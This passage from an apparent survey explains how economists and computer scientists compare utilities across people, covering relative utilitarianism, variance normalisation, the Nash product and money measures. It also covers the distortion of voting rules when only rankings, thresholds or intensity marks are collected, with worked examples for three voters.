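| Sum | 1.43 | 1.89 | 1.20 |

Option y wins, and it still wins if Cat multiplies all her numbers by 4. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this as a strategic reason for rescaling, since nobody can outweigh the others by reporting enormous utilities. But Ann can still gain by lying about her middle option. If she claims that y is as bad as z, the sum for y falls to 1 and her favourite, x, wins. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no rescaling that respects unanimity and has no dictator is immune to lying.

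*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) derives the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms, applied to preferences among gambles. The main change is to the independence axiom, which no longer requires the group to ignore changes in the intensity of people's preferences. The weaker axiom, independence of redundant alternatives, lets the group disregard an option only if some gamble among the other options is exactly as good for everybody. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) adapts this axiom to people who disagree about probabilities, and derives a rule that averages their beliefs and adds up their rescaled utilities.

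Karni and Weymark (2024) give a shorter argument in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*. They measure the strength of a preference by the chance of getting one's best option instead of one's worst. Suppose a change is as good for Ann as a 10-percentage-point increase in that chance, as bad for Ben as a 10-point decrease, and leaves everyone else indifferent. Their impartiality axiom requires the group to be indifferent too. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the group adds up weighted utilities, so 0.1 times Ann's weight must equal 0.1 times Ben's, which means their weights are equal. If people's preferences vary enough, the same argument works for every pair of people.

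Karni and Weymark admit that their measure treats people as having equal capacities for well-being even if their capacities differ, and present this as an ethical judgement. The axiom therefore assumes most of the conclusion. Someone who doubts that Ann's full range matters as much as Ben's has no reason to accept the axiom.

### Which options set the range

Suppose the group adds an option w, with a utility of 2 for Ann, −90 for Ben and 4 for Cat. All three prefer x to w, so the group has no reason to choose w.

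| Rescaled sums | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without w | 1.43 | 1.89 | 1.20 | – |
| With w | 2.33 | 1.89 | 1.92 | 0.25 |

The winner changes from y to x because Ben's range has grown from 10 to 100. The step from x to y used to cover his whole range and now covers a tenth of it. Anyone who wants to stop y therefore has a reason to put w on the list. Arrow noticed in 1951 that adding or deleting dominated options could affect the rule (*Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024).

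A group should sometimes pay attention to options it would never choose. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) uses an example by the economist David Pearce, in which four children prefer x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to y, which gives them 1,000. A fifth child has a fatal illness and prefers y, which would cure it. Suppose there are also four outcomes in each of which a different one of the first four children dies. Those children's scales then run from 0 for dying to 1 for having 1,001 toys, so losing one toy is a tiny step. The sum across all five children is close to 5 for y and only 4 for x.

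Peitler and Schlag characterise two versions of the rule. One rescales over the menu, the options available now, and the other over all options that could conceivably be available. Each version can ignore an option that lies within everyone's existing range, but w lies outside at least one person's range.

With only two options on the menu, every person who isn't indifferent gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so rescaling over the menu becomes majority voting. Ann, Ben and Cat's pairwise choices would then cycle again. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prove that every method which rescales separately for each menu, by range or by another statistic, can produce such cycles. Rescaling for each menu also removes any difference in how much is at stake for Ann from one decision to another. Rescaling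 over all conceivable options avoids both problems, but somebody has to decide whether to include w, and in the example that choice determines the winner.

### Equal spread

Sen argued in 1970 that equalising the range between the utilities of each person's worst and best options has no special claim to fairness, since one could equally set each person's worst option to 0 and make their utilities add up to 1. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli similarly asked why one shouldn't equalise the distance between the average option and the best.

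Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord answer that some of these choices are better than others, because a rescaling should give everyone an equal say. They write mainly about a person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the same mathematics applies to a group of people. Suppose one person finds most options nearly ideal and a few terrible, and another person has exactly the opposite utilities. Sen's and Sepielli's methods give these two people unequal influence despite this symmetry.

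Equal range passes this test but fails another. Suppose there are ten options. Paul scores five of them at 0 and the other five at 100. Three other people each score one option at 0, four at 40, four at 60 and one at 100. If Paul would lose 100 from a choice and each of the others would gain 20, equal range counts his loss as 1 and their total gain as 0.6, so Paul's preference prevails. It prevails because each of the others has two extreme options that widen their range.

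The proposed remedy divides each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. This gives everyone the same variance. Paul's standard deviation is 50 and the others' is about 24, so after the division he loses 2 and they gain 2.5.

There are two formal arguments for this, each with its own definition of a person's say.

- Someone who gives all options the same number has no influence on the result, so a person's say is the distance from their list of utilities to the nearest list of equal numbers. If we measure distance in the ordinary geometric way, this is proportional to the standard deviation. But if we look only at the largest deviation, we get equal range again.
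- A person's say is how much they could expect to gain, in their own rescaled utility, from slightly more voting weight. Only equal variance makes this the same for everyone. If we count the chance of changing the result and ignore how much it matters, we get a different rule, which equalises the average gap between two options.

So the case for equal variance depends on a choice of geometry in the first argument and a definition of power in the second. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord call their choices the most natural and their conclusion tentative.

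In the running example, all three methods choose y before w appears and x afterwards.

| What is equal for everyone | x | y | z | Winner with w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1.43 | 1.89 | 1.20 | x |
| Total gain over the worst option | 0.83 | 1.30 | 0.87 | x |
| Standard deviation | −0.21 | 0.81 | −0.59 | x |

Equal variance also depends on how one counts options. If the list contains eight versions of x instead of one, Cat's weight relative to Ann's rises from 1.40 to 1.70, while under equal range it stays at 1.29. Anyone using equal variance therefore has to decide how much each option counts, as well as which options are possible.

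### Gains over a reference point

The Nash product needs no exchange rate between units. It starts from a reference point r, an outcome that is worse for everyone than the options under discussion, and multiplies people's gains over it:

(u₁(x) − u₁(r)) × … × (uₙ(x) − uₙ(r)).

In 1950, John Nash introduced the product of people's utility gains as a way to solve bargaining problems, measuring gains from a reference point where they fail to agree. In 1979, Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura made the product a rule for whole societies. Rescaling one person's utilities doesn't affect how the rule ranks outcomes, but moving the reference point can.

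| Utilities at r for Ann, Ben and Cat | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −1, 2 | 10 × 1 × 4 = 40 | 9 × 11 × 1 = 99 | 1 × 3 × 8 = 24 |
| 0, −10, 2 | 10 × 10 × 4 = 400 | 9 × 20 × 1 = 180 | 1 × 12 × 8 = 96 |

In the first row, moving from x to y multiplies Ben's gain over the reference point by eleven. In the second row, the move only doubles it, because he is far above the reference point under x. Lowering the reference point weakens his claim to y, much as option w did under equal range.

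Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of the logarithms of people's gains, so a 1 per cent increase in anyone's gain counts the same. An extra unit therefore counts most for whoever has gained least. At option y in the first row, one more unit for Cat counts nine times as much as one more for Ann. An option that leaves someone at the reference point scores zero, whatever it does for the others.

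The logarithms also make the group's preferences violate the expected-utility axioms, and Peitler and Schlag object to this. In Diamond's example of the indivisible good, giving it to one person scores 1 × 0 = 0, while a coin toss scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Anyone who agrees with Diamond that the coin toss is better will consider the violation an advantage.

### The smallest noticeable difference

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a psychological unit, writing that "just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz worked out a version for group decisions. They assumed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels of satisfaction and that a step from one level to the next has the same ethical weight for everyone, so the group can add up levels across people.

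The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce showed how to find such steps in people's choices. Nobody can taste the difference between a cup of coffee with n grains of sugar and one with n + 1, but most people care whether their coffee has no sugar or several spoonfuls. A person can therefore be indifferent between each cup and the next without being indifferent between the first and the last. In Luce's model, a person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) − u(y) is greater than a threshold δ, the just noticeable difference. We can then measure how far apart two options are by counting the steps of size δ between them, without using gambles.

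Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, use these steps to compare people. They assume that the group has a threshold too, δ₀, and they require consistency. If only Ann's bundle of goods changes, the group prefers the change exactly when Ann does. When her utility rises by exactly δ, the change is at the limit of what she can notice, so it must also be at the limit of what the group can notice, and the group's utility rises by δ₀. The same is true of Ben's smallest noticeable gain. For allocations that are whole numbers of steps apart, the group's utility is therefore

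u₀ = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ.

The weights depend on the half of the axiom that makes the group ignore changes Ann can't notice. Without it, the group could respond to those changes and could give her a larger weight.

Suppose the smallest noticeable difference is 0.5 for Ann and Ben and 0.2 for Cat, on their original scales. The totals are then 50 steps for x, 53 for y and 56 for z, so z wins. Because Cat notices smaller differences, each unit on her original scale counts two and a half times as much as a unit on Ann's or Ben's.

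In 1975 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng derived a similar rule from a different axiom, under which the group must prefer an option if at least half its members prefer it and nobody has the opposite preference. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this would let a group take one cent from Ann and give it to Ben whenever Ben notices the change and Ann doesn't. Their own axiom applies only when one person's bundle changes and everyone else's stays exactly the same.

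The unit fits some common moral judgements. A disabled driver is likely to notice every 100 metres between the car and the door, while a healthy driver may not. In a separate note, Argenziano and Gilboa cite Weber's law, under which noticeable steps are equal in size on a logarithmic scale. If people notice changes of 1 per cent in their income, an extra $100 is about 70 steps at an income of $100 and one step at an income of $10,000.

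Counting noticeable steps works badly in other cases. If a wine connoisseur and a novice have to share a fine bottle and an ordinary one, the connoisseur gets the fine one because he notices more steps between them. Argenziano and Gilboa think this seems unfair because the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, and they show that a group that also counts the steps people could notice in the future may invest in developing the novice's taste. This helps only novices who can learn. Another problem is that someone in severe pain may notice few gradations and still have a great deal at stake.

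The unit isn't fully determined either. Psychologists usually set the threshold at the point where a person identifies the larger of two quantities 75 per cent of the time. If they used 60 or 90 per cent instead, the ratio between two people's thresholds could be different, and so could the weight each person gets.

### Money

Money seems to be a unit that people already share. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) considers two people who want the same indivisible item, which is worth $100 to one and $50 to the other. If each person's number is on a private scale, the first person's 100 could just as well be written as 50, so neither has a stronger claim. If the numbers are the amounts they would pay, the item should go to the first person. The sum of such valuations is a standard measure in economics, called economic surplus.

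For small amounts, willingness to pay equals the gain in utility divided by the utility of one more dollar. An extra dollar usually adds less utility for a richer person. If utility is the logarithm of income, a person with $200,000 will pay about ten times as much as a person with $20,000 for the same gain in utility. Adding up willingness to pay therefore gives the richer person's utility about ten times the weight.

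In the running example, suppose the original units are comparable, Ann and Ben would each pay $100 per unit, and Cat, who is richer, would pay $400 per unit. Total willingness to pay is then $3,400 for x, $3,100 for y and $4,300 for z. Cat's higher income changes the winner from y to z.

Some economists correct for this by weighting people's dollars in benefit-cost analysis. Hammitt (2026) explains in *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* that the weights should reflect differences in how much income affects people's well-being and the social value of improving that well-being. But setting the first part requires already knowing how one person's utility compares with another's, which is what money was supposed to measure. Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber instead rescale utilities so that one more dollar is worth the same to everyone at the poverty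 line. This replaces the comparison with an ethical choice about the income level at which people should count equally.

### A unit that raises everyone's utility equally

Luce and Raiffa wrote in 1957 that comparisons between people seem to lack an "outside thing" that both people could measure. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) work out what such a thing would have to be. They start from quasilinear utility, u = v(q) + m, where m is the amount of one particular good and q stands for other goods. One more unit of that particular good adds exactly 1 to a person's utility, whatever the person already has. If everyone's utility has this form, the good is a common unit, which economists call a numeraire.

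The good doesn't have to be a physical one. A virtual commodity is a family of transformations φₜ that turn one social state into another. Applying φ₀ changes nothing, and applying φₜ and then φₛ has the same effect as applying φₛ₊ₜ. It is a unit for a utility function u if

u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every feasible t. People's utilities are interpersonally comparable if one family of transformations is a unit for all of them. For example, φₜ might multiply everyone's consumption by eᵗ. That adds t to the logarithm of each person's consumption, so utilities of this logarithmic form are comparable.

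Caradonna and Raines then show that d'Aspremont and Gevers's utilitarian theorem still holds when the group considers only utilities that are comparable in this sense. The older theorem assumed comparable units, which the virtual commodity now provides.

A common unit does not always exist. The unit has to be good for everyone, so from any starting point, some small change must benefit everyone. Gambles over x, y and z allow no such change, because every shift in the probabilities hurts at least one of Ann, Ben and Cat. The theory therefore gives them no common scale.

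Adding w creates a common unit, because everybody gains when probability moves from w to x. But other shifts in probability also benefit everybody, and each defines a different unit.

| Shift that counts as one unit for everyone | Gains on the original scales (Ann, Ben, Cat) | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From w to x | 8, 90, 2 | 4.25 | 2.74 | 5.15 |
| From w to an even chance of x or z | 3.5, 91, 4 | 4.36 | 3.43 | 2.81 |

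The first unit makes z the winner and the second makes x the winner. With these four options, a shift exists for any positive weights, including the equal weights under which y wins. Caradonna and Raines accept that several units may qualify, and that a planner then needs further economic or ethical reasons to choose among them. Their theory identifies when a planner can consistently treat several scales as having a common unit. They say it doesn't measure what people feel. In the first row of the table, a gain of 90 for Ben and a gain of 2 for Cat both count as one unit by definition, but whether they matter equally remains open.

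Caradonna and Raines consider gambles over sums of money and assume that everyone prefers more money to less and satisfies the expected-utility axioms. They show that if the group is large and varied enough, a common unit can take only the forms below.

| Common unit | What the group adds up | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed shift of probability that everyone likes | Expected utilities, with weights that depend on the shift | Harsanyi's weighted sum |
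| A fixed shift from the lowest prize to the highest | Utilities with equal ranges | Relative utilitarianism |
| An equal percentage increase in the chances of all prizes except the lowest | Logarithms of gains over the lowest prize | Nash product |
| A combination of a shift and a percentage increase | Logarithms of av + b | A mixture |

In the last row, v is a person's expected utility measured from the lowest prize. The number a is the same for everyone, while b can differ from person to person.

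This partly answers Weymark's objection that Harsanyi could just as well have added the squares of expected utilities, because suitably scaled expected utilities have a common unit that their squares generally lack. But their logarithms also have one, so the result doesn't settle whether to add gains or multiply them.

Money can fail the test even when it is adjusted for prices. A money-metric utility is the amount a household would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. In an example by Caradonna and Raines, three households have incomes of 1, 1 and 2, and spend 20, 50 and 80 per cent of their income on the first of two goods. A planner can raise the same small amount of revenue by taxing either good.

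| Loss per unit of revenue | Tax on the first good | Tax on the second good |
|---|---|---|
| In the common unit, a percentage of consumption | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| In money-metric utility | 1.55 | 1.31 |

Total welfare in the common unit is higher when the first good is taxed. The money-metric total is higher when the second is taxed, because it gives most weight to the richest household, which spends most of its income on the first good.

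The three money-metric utilities have no common unit. When each good is available in a quantity of 1, six times the rate of change of the first household's utility, minus nine times the second's, plus four times the third's, is zero for every small change in the quantities. A change that raised all three utilities at a rate of 1 would instead give 6 − 9 + 4 = 1, so no such change exists. The economist Paul Samuelson called adding up money-metric utilities a "perversion" in 1974.

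## How much is lost when only rankings are collected

Suppose a group has agreed on a common unit but asks people only for rankings, because they are easier to give than numbers. The group then has to choose without knowing the utilities it wants to add up. In 2006 the computer scientists Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein proposed a measure of how bad the resulting choice can be, which they called distortion.

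### The worst-case ratio

Distortion compares the highest total utility any option offers with the total utility of the option a rule picks. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) defines it in three steps.

1. For one set of utilities, divide the best option's total by the chosen option's total.
2. For one set of rankings, take the largest such ratio over all utilities that fit the rankings.
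3. For a rule, take the largest value over all possible sets of rankings.

A rule with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, and one with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best total.

The ratio has no upper limit unless the utilities are restricted. If Ann prefers x to y and Ben prefers y to x, either choice can be arbitrarily bad, because one person's stake may be a million times the other's. Most of this research therefore assumes that utilities are never negative and that each person's utilities add up to 1 across the options. Ann's utilities of 10, 9 and 1 become 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05.

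| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Cat | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Sum | 0.82 | 1.44 | 0.74 |

Ebadian and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, each person divides their utility equally among their top few options and gives the others nothing. This is because all other utilities that fit a ranking are mixtures of these equal splits, and a mixture is never worse than the worst of its parts.

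Suppose the group picks y. In the worst case, Ann cares only about x, Cat likes z and x equally and gives y nothing, and Ben likes all three options equally. The total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 for x but only 1/3 for y, so the ratio is 5.5. The rankings are symmetric, so x and z have the same worst case. A lottery that gives each option a one-third chance does much better. Its expected total is always 1, because three people's utilities add up to 3 across three options. No option can total more than 11/6, so the ratio is at most 11/6, or about 1.83.

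With the utilities in the table, picking x instead of y loses a factor of only 1.77. Distortion is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't predict the usual loss. Two rules can have the same distortion even if one does better in nearly every ordinary election. Ebadian and colleagues point out that preferences in practice often have a structure that excludes the worst examples, and give a fast method for finding the lottery with the lowest distortion for the rankings at hand. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) extends the definition to rankings that contain random errors.

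### Why plurality does well and Borda does not

With m options, the lowest distortion that a rule can guarantee without using chance is m², up to a constant factor, as Shah (2026) notes in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*. Plurality voting, which picks the option with the most first places, achieves this. With n voters, the winner has at least n/m first places, each worth at least 1/m to the voter. The winner's total is therefore at least n/m², while no option can total more than n. If there are fewer voters than options, the limit falls to nm, again up to a constant factor (*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, 2025).

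The Borda rule has no such limit, as three voters and four options show.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | d | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | d | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | d | a | b |

Option d wins under the Borda rule with 6 points, against 4 for each of the others. If all three voters care only about their favourite, d's total utility is zero, so the ratio of the highest total utility to the winner's is infinite. Plurality picks a, b or c. If it picks a, the ratio is at most 6.33, which occurs when voter 1 likes all the options equally, voter 2 divides their utility equally among b, d and c, and voter 3 cares only about c.

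Plurality does better on distortion because a first place guarantees at least some utility and a second place guarantees none, but that doesn't make it the better rule. If each voter's utilities are 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 and 0 from first choice to last, option d has a total of 1.35 and the others have 0.55 each. The Borda rule then picks d and loses nothing, while plurality picks one of the others, even though d's total is about 2.5 times as large.

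The same pattern shows why rules that don't use chance can't do much better than order m². Suppose m − 1 voters each have a different favourite but share a second choice.

- If the rule picks the shared second choice, that option may be worth nothing to anyone.
- If it picks one voter's favourite, that voter may like all the options equally, while each of the others divides their utility between their own favourite and the shared second choice. The second choice then has a total of 1/m + (m − 2)/2, and the chosen option has 1/m.

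The second ratio is 1 + m(m − 2)/2, which is 5 for four options and 4,901 for a hundred.

Lotteries can lower the distortion to order √m. Even picking an option at random guarantees a distortion of at most m. Each person's utilities add up to 1, so the expected total is n/m and no option's total can exceed n. A better lottery picks at random half the time. In the other half, it gives an option 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on, and picks options with probabilities proportional to their points. A person's third choice can be worth at most 1/3 to them, so an option with a large total must have many points and a good chance of being picked. According to Ebadian and colleagues, the best lotteries based on points have a distortion of order √(m log m), and a more complicated rule lowers this to order √m.

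No lottery can do better than order √m. Suppose a hundred voters choose among a hundred options, and ten options are each the favourite of ten voters. Any lottery must give at least one of these favourites a chance of 1/10 or less. If its ten supporters care about nothing else and everyone else is indifferent, its total is 10.9 and every other option's is 0.9. The lottery's expected total is then at most 1.9, so the ratio is at least 5.7. This is far below 4,901, but few towns would choose a hospital site by lottery.

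### People and options as points

The other main model represents people and options as points in a space that nobody can observe. The distance between a person and an option measures how bad the option is for that person, so people rank nearer options higher. The distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In this model, distortion is the chosen option's average distance from people divided by the lowest average distance of any option.

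With two options and evenly divided voters, no deterministic rule can guarantee less than 3. Suppose a and b are 2 units apart and the rule picks a. The voters who prefer b could all be exactly at b, while those who prefer a are almost midway between the two, slightly closer to a.

| | Cost of a | Cost of b |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who prefer b | 2 | 0 |
| Voters who prefer a | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 0.5 |

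If the rule picks b instead, it does just as badly in the mirror-image case. Tossing a coin gives an expected cost of 1 in either case, which is twice the minimum.

The ratio can't exceed 3 if at least half the voters prefer a to b. Let D be the distance between the options.

1. Everyone who prefers a is at least D/2 from b, since otherwise b would be nearer to them than a. The average cost of b is therefore at least D/4.
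2. For everyone else, a is at most D farther away than b. They are at most half the voters, so the average cost of a exceeds that of b by at most D/2.
3. This excess is at most twice the average cost of b, so the average cost of a is at most three times that of b.

With more options, there may be none that beats every other by a majority, so this argument isn't enough. But in 2020 Vasilis Gkatzelis, Daniel Halpern and Nisarg Shah proved that some option always has a distortion of at most 3. A simpler rule with the same guarantee, Plurality Veto, gives each option a point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those that still have points, and the option whose point is removed last wins. If Ann goes first, then Ben, then Cat, they remove the points of z, x and y, so y wins, but if Ben starts and Ann goes last, z wins.

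Plurality does well when utilities add up to 1, but it does badly in this model. Suppose nine of ten options are at practically the same point and the tenth is 2 units away. Nine-tenths of the voters are located with the nine options and split their votes evenly among them. The other voters are midway between the two locations and prefer the tenth option, which wins if it gets one extra vote. Its average distance from the voters is 1.9, against 0.1 for any of the others, a ratio of 19. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) warns that a rule designed for one model may do badly under the other, though Shah reports that some rules are close to the optimum in both.

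### How low lotteries can go

The best guarantee for lotteries in the metric model depends on how much of the rankings the rule is given. The first three values in the table are exact, and *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026) lists them together.

| What the rule knows | Lowest distortion that a lottery can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Which option a majority prefers in each pair | 4 |
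| What share of voters prefers each option in each pair | 3 |
| How voters as a whole rank each set of three options | 7/3 |
| Everyone's full ranking | Between 2.1126 and 2.1248 |

Picking a random voter's favourite guarantees a distortion of at most 3 − 2/n with n voters, according to *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026). A rule published in 2024 was the first to guarantee less than 3 in large groups, with a bound of 2.753. Two independent papers reached 2.5 in 2026. Shah then lowered the bound to 2.1441, and in concurrent work Cai, Frank and colleagues reached 2.1248 in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026). The remaining gap to the best known lower bound is about 0.012, which matters more for the theory than for running elections.

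The newest rules come from a game in which two players each name an option and a randomly chosen voter decides which is better. The best strategy is a lottery over the options. For Ann, Ben and Cat, it gives each option a one-third chance, as in rock, paper, scissors. In a harder version, one player draws two options from a lottery, the other names one, and the voter picks their favourite of the three. The first player's best lottery guarantees a distortion of at most 7/3. In 2025, in work on choosing committees, Charikar, Lassota and colleagues generalised the game further by changing how much credit a rival option gets for the share of the lottery that a voter ranks below it. Cai and colleagues then searched this family of games for the version with the lowest distortion.

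Both of the latest papers rely heavily on AI models. Shah guided OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in producing his proofs, and Cai and colleagues say the main ideas in their analysis came from the same model and later from GPT-6 Astra.

A group that wants a lottery people can easily follow can use less randomness. In *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness*, Cai, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) use the rankings to make a short list, then draw the winner from it with equal chances. This still keeps distortion slightly below 3.

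### What each model assumes about people

In both models, people give only rankings, and an assumption makes the strength of their preferences comparable. One model assumes that each person's utilities add up to 1, so Ann's total across the options counts as much as Ben's. Like giving everyone's utilities the same range, this makes a person's weight depend on which options are on the list. The metric model needs no such rule because, as Shah explains, a shared space already puts everyone's distances from the options on one scale. A unit of distance counts the same for everyone, so the model can't represent two people at the same point if one cares more than the other.

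Cai and colleagues defend the metric model on the grounds that a rule with low distortion must do reasonably well in every space that fits the rankings, so nobody needs to know which space is right. This answers doubts about the choice of space, but not about whether different people's costs have a common unit.

A ratio of totals is also meaningful only if the utilities have a common zero, which the utilitarian rule doesn't require. We can turn the original utilities of Ann, Ben and Cat into distances by subtracting each from 14.5, the smallest number that makes the distances obey the triangle inequality.

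| | Distance to x | Distance to y | Distance to z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| Ben | 14.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| Cat | 8.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 |
| Sum | 27.5 | 21.5 | 30.5 |

The disutility of picking x is 6 units higher than that of picking y, a ratio of 1.28. If we subtract the utilities from 114.5 instead, the gaps between the options stay the same, but the ratio falls to 1.02. A metric distortion of 3 therefore doesn't mean that the group loses less than it would with a distortion of 5.5 in the other model.

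### Asking for one number

A few numbers can make up for much of what rankings leave out. Suppose each person divides 100 points among the options in proportion to their utilities, and the group asks only how many points their favourite gets. Ann would say 50, Ben 83 and Cat 53. For each option, the group adds up the answers from the people who rank it first, then picks the option with the largest sum, which is y.

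This guarantees a distortion of at most m. Nobody gives any option more points than they give their favourite, so no option's total can exceed the sum of all the answers. With m options, at least one must receive 1/m or more of that sum. The guarantee holds even if each person's points don't add up to 100, as long as the answers are in a common unit.

Georgios Amanatidis and colleagues worked out how much rules that don't use chance gain from asking people further questions. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results.

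| Numbers asked of each person, besides a ranking | Order of the distortion |
|---|---|
| None | m² |
| One | m |
| About log m | √m |
| About log² m | Constant |

The logarithms come from searching a ranking by repeated halving. To find where Ann's utilities drop below a tenth of her favourite's, the group asks her about the middle option, then about the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. With 1,000 options this takes about ten questions. Repeating the search for about log m different cutoffs gives a rough picture of all her utilities, with an error that doesn't grow with m. The third row now seems to use more questions than necessary. According to Shah, he and Soroush Ebadian showed in 2025 that two well-chosen questions per person give order √m, and that k questions give order m^(1/k).

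The form of people's answers can matter more than their length. Shah notes that a well-designed short message may give lower distortion than a much longer full ranking.

### Approving everything above a threshold

A person who can't put a number on an option may still be able to say whether it is worth more than some fixed amount. With threshold approvals, the group announces one or more thresholds, the same for everyone, and each person sorts the options into the ranges these thresholds create. People don't have to rank the options within a range.

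Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris (2026), in *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting*, study this for utilities that add up to 1. Their paper is about choosing a committee, but the results also apply to choosing a single winner. Their rule replaces each utility with the lower end of its group and picks the option with the largest sum. The rule's guarantee has a short proof.

1. With t thresholds, let each be (2m)^(1/t) times smaller than the one before, starting from 1, so that the lowest is 1/(2m).
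2. The best option has an average utility of at least 1/m. Treating utilities below the lowest threshold as zero therefore removes at most half of its total.
3. The rule understates every other utility by a factor of at most (2m)^(1/t). The distortion is therefore at most 2(2m)^(1/t).

A lottery guarantees 2m^(1/(t+1)) if it uses this rule half the time, with slightly different thresholds, and otherwise picks an option at random. These formulas give the following values for 100 options.

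| Thresholds | Guarantee without chance | Guarantee with a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 20 |
| 2 | 28.3 | 9.3 |
| 7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

For comparison, a rule that uses only rankings and no randomness can't guarantee a distortion below 4,901. Latifian and colleagues also prove that no other choice of thresholds does better by more than a constant factor.

But the single threshold for 100 options is 1/200. Voters would have to know whether an option gives them at least half a per cent of the total utility they would get from all the options together, and they would all have to mean the same thing by that share. The result also depends on where the threshold is set. For Ann, Ben and Cat, a threshold of 0.4 gives y two approvals and the other options one each. At 1/6, the threshold the formula requires for three options, every option gets two approvals.

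### Marking strong preferences on a ranking

Abbaszadeh and colleagues study a ballot that collects less information. Anson Kahng, Mohamad Latifian and Nisarg Shah introduced it in 2023. People rank the options and mark where the difference between one option and the next matters a lot to them.

Abbaszadeh and colleagues use the metric model to define the marks. A step counts as strong when the distance to the better option is at most α times the distance to the next one, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 1/2, the next option has to be at least twice as far away. A smaller α requires a bigger difference. At α = 1 every step counts as strong, so the marks add no information to the ranking.

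With the distances above and α = 1/2, Ann and Ben both mark the step from y to z, and Cat has no strong step. Both marks favour y over z, and Ben's also puts y well ahead of x, so they help to break the tie in the rankings. But if we subtract the original utilities from 20 instead of 14.5, nobody has a strong step any more, even though the gaps between options are the same. This is because what people mark also depends on how far the options are from their ideal.

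How much the marks help also depends on whether people must use them. If marks are optional, a missing mark gives no information, and the best guarantee stays at 3 because everyone might leave out every mark. If people must mark every strong step and no others, a missing mark shows that the next option isn't much farther away. Most of the results are for this case.

#### What the marks cannot do

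With mandatory marks, the distortion of any rule that doesn't use chance is at least

1 + 2 × max(α, (1 − αʰ) / (1 + αʰ)),

where h is half the number of options, rounded down. Two voters who disagree about two options show where both parts come from. Let α = 1/2, let voter 1 prefer a and voter 2 prefer b, and suppose the rule picks the option with the higher cost.

| | Voter 1's distances to a and b | Voter 2's distances to a and b | Total costs of a and b | Ratio |
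|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark their preference | 0, 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 4 | 2 |
| Neither does | 1, 1 | 4, 2 | 5, 3 | 1.67 |

On an ordinary ballot, voter 2 could be exactly at b and 2 units from a, which would give a ratio of 3. The missing mark in the second row rules this out, because it means a is at most twice as far from voter 2 as b is.

Long rankings weaken this protection. If each unmarked step can almost double the distance, five in a row can multiply it by nearly 32. With ten options and α = 1/2, the lower bound is 2.88, and it approaches 3 as the number of options grows.

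#### When the marks help

The guarantee improves when everyone has a strong step near the top of their ranking. If each person has at most k unmarked steps before the first strong one, a rule in the paper has a distortion of at most 2 + max(α, tₖ). Here t₁ = (1 − α)/(1 + 3α), and tₖ rises towards 1 as k grows. For k = 1, the best value of α is 1/3, which guarantees a distortion of at most about 2.33. For α = 1/2, the formula gives these guarantees:

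| Unmarked steps before the first strong one, at most | Guaranteed distortion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.65 |
| 3 | 2.86 |
| 4 | 2.95 |

The rule adapts the one that Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah used to prove the bound of 3. Their rule gives each person's single point to their first choice. It then picks a winner for which the points can be handed back out, one to each person, so that everyone's point comes from an option they like no better than the winner. Such a winner always exists. Abbaszadeh and colleagues instead spread each person's point over several options. With α = 1/2 and one unmarked step, the first choice gets 0.6 and the second 0.4. They find the best shares by solving a game between two players with opposed interests.

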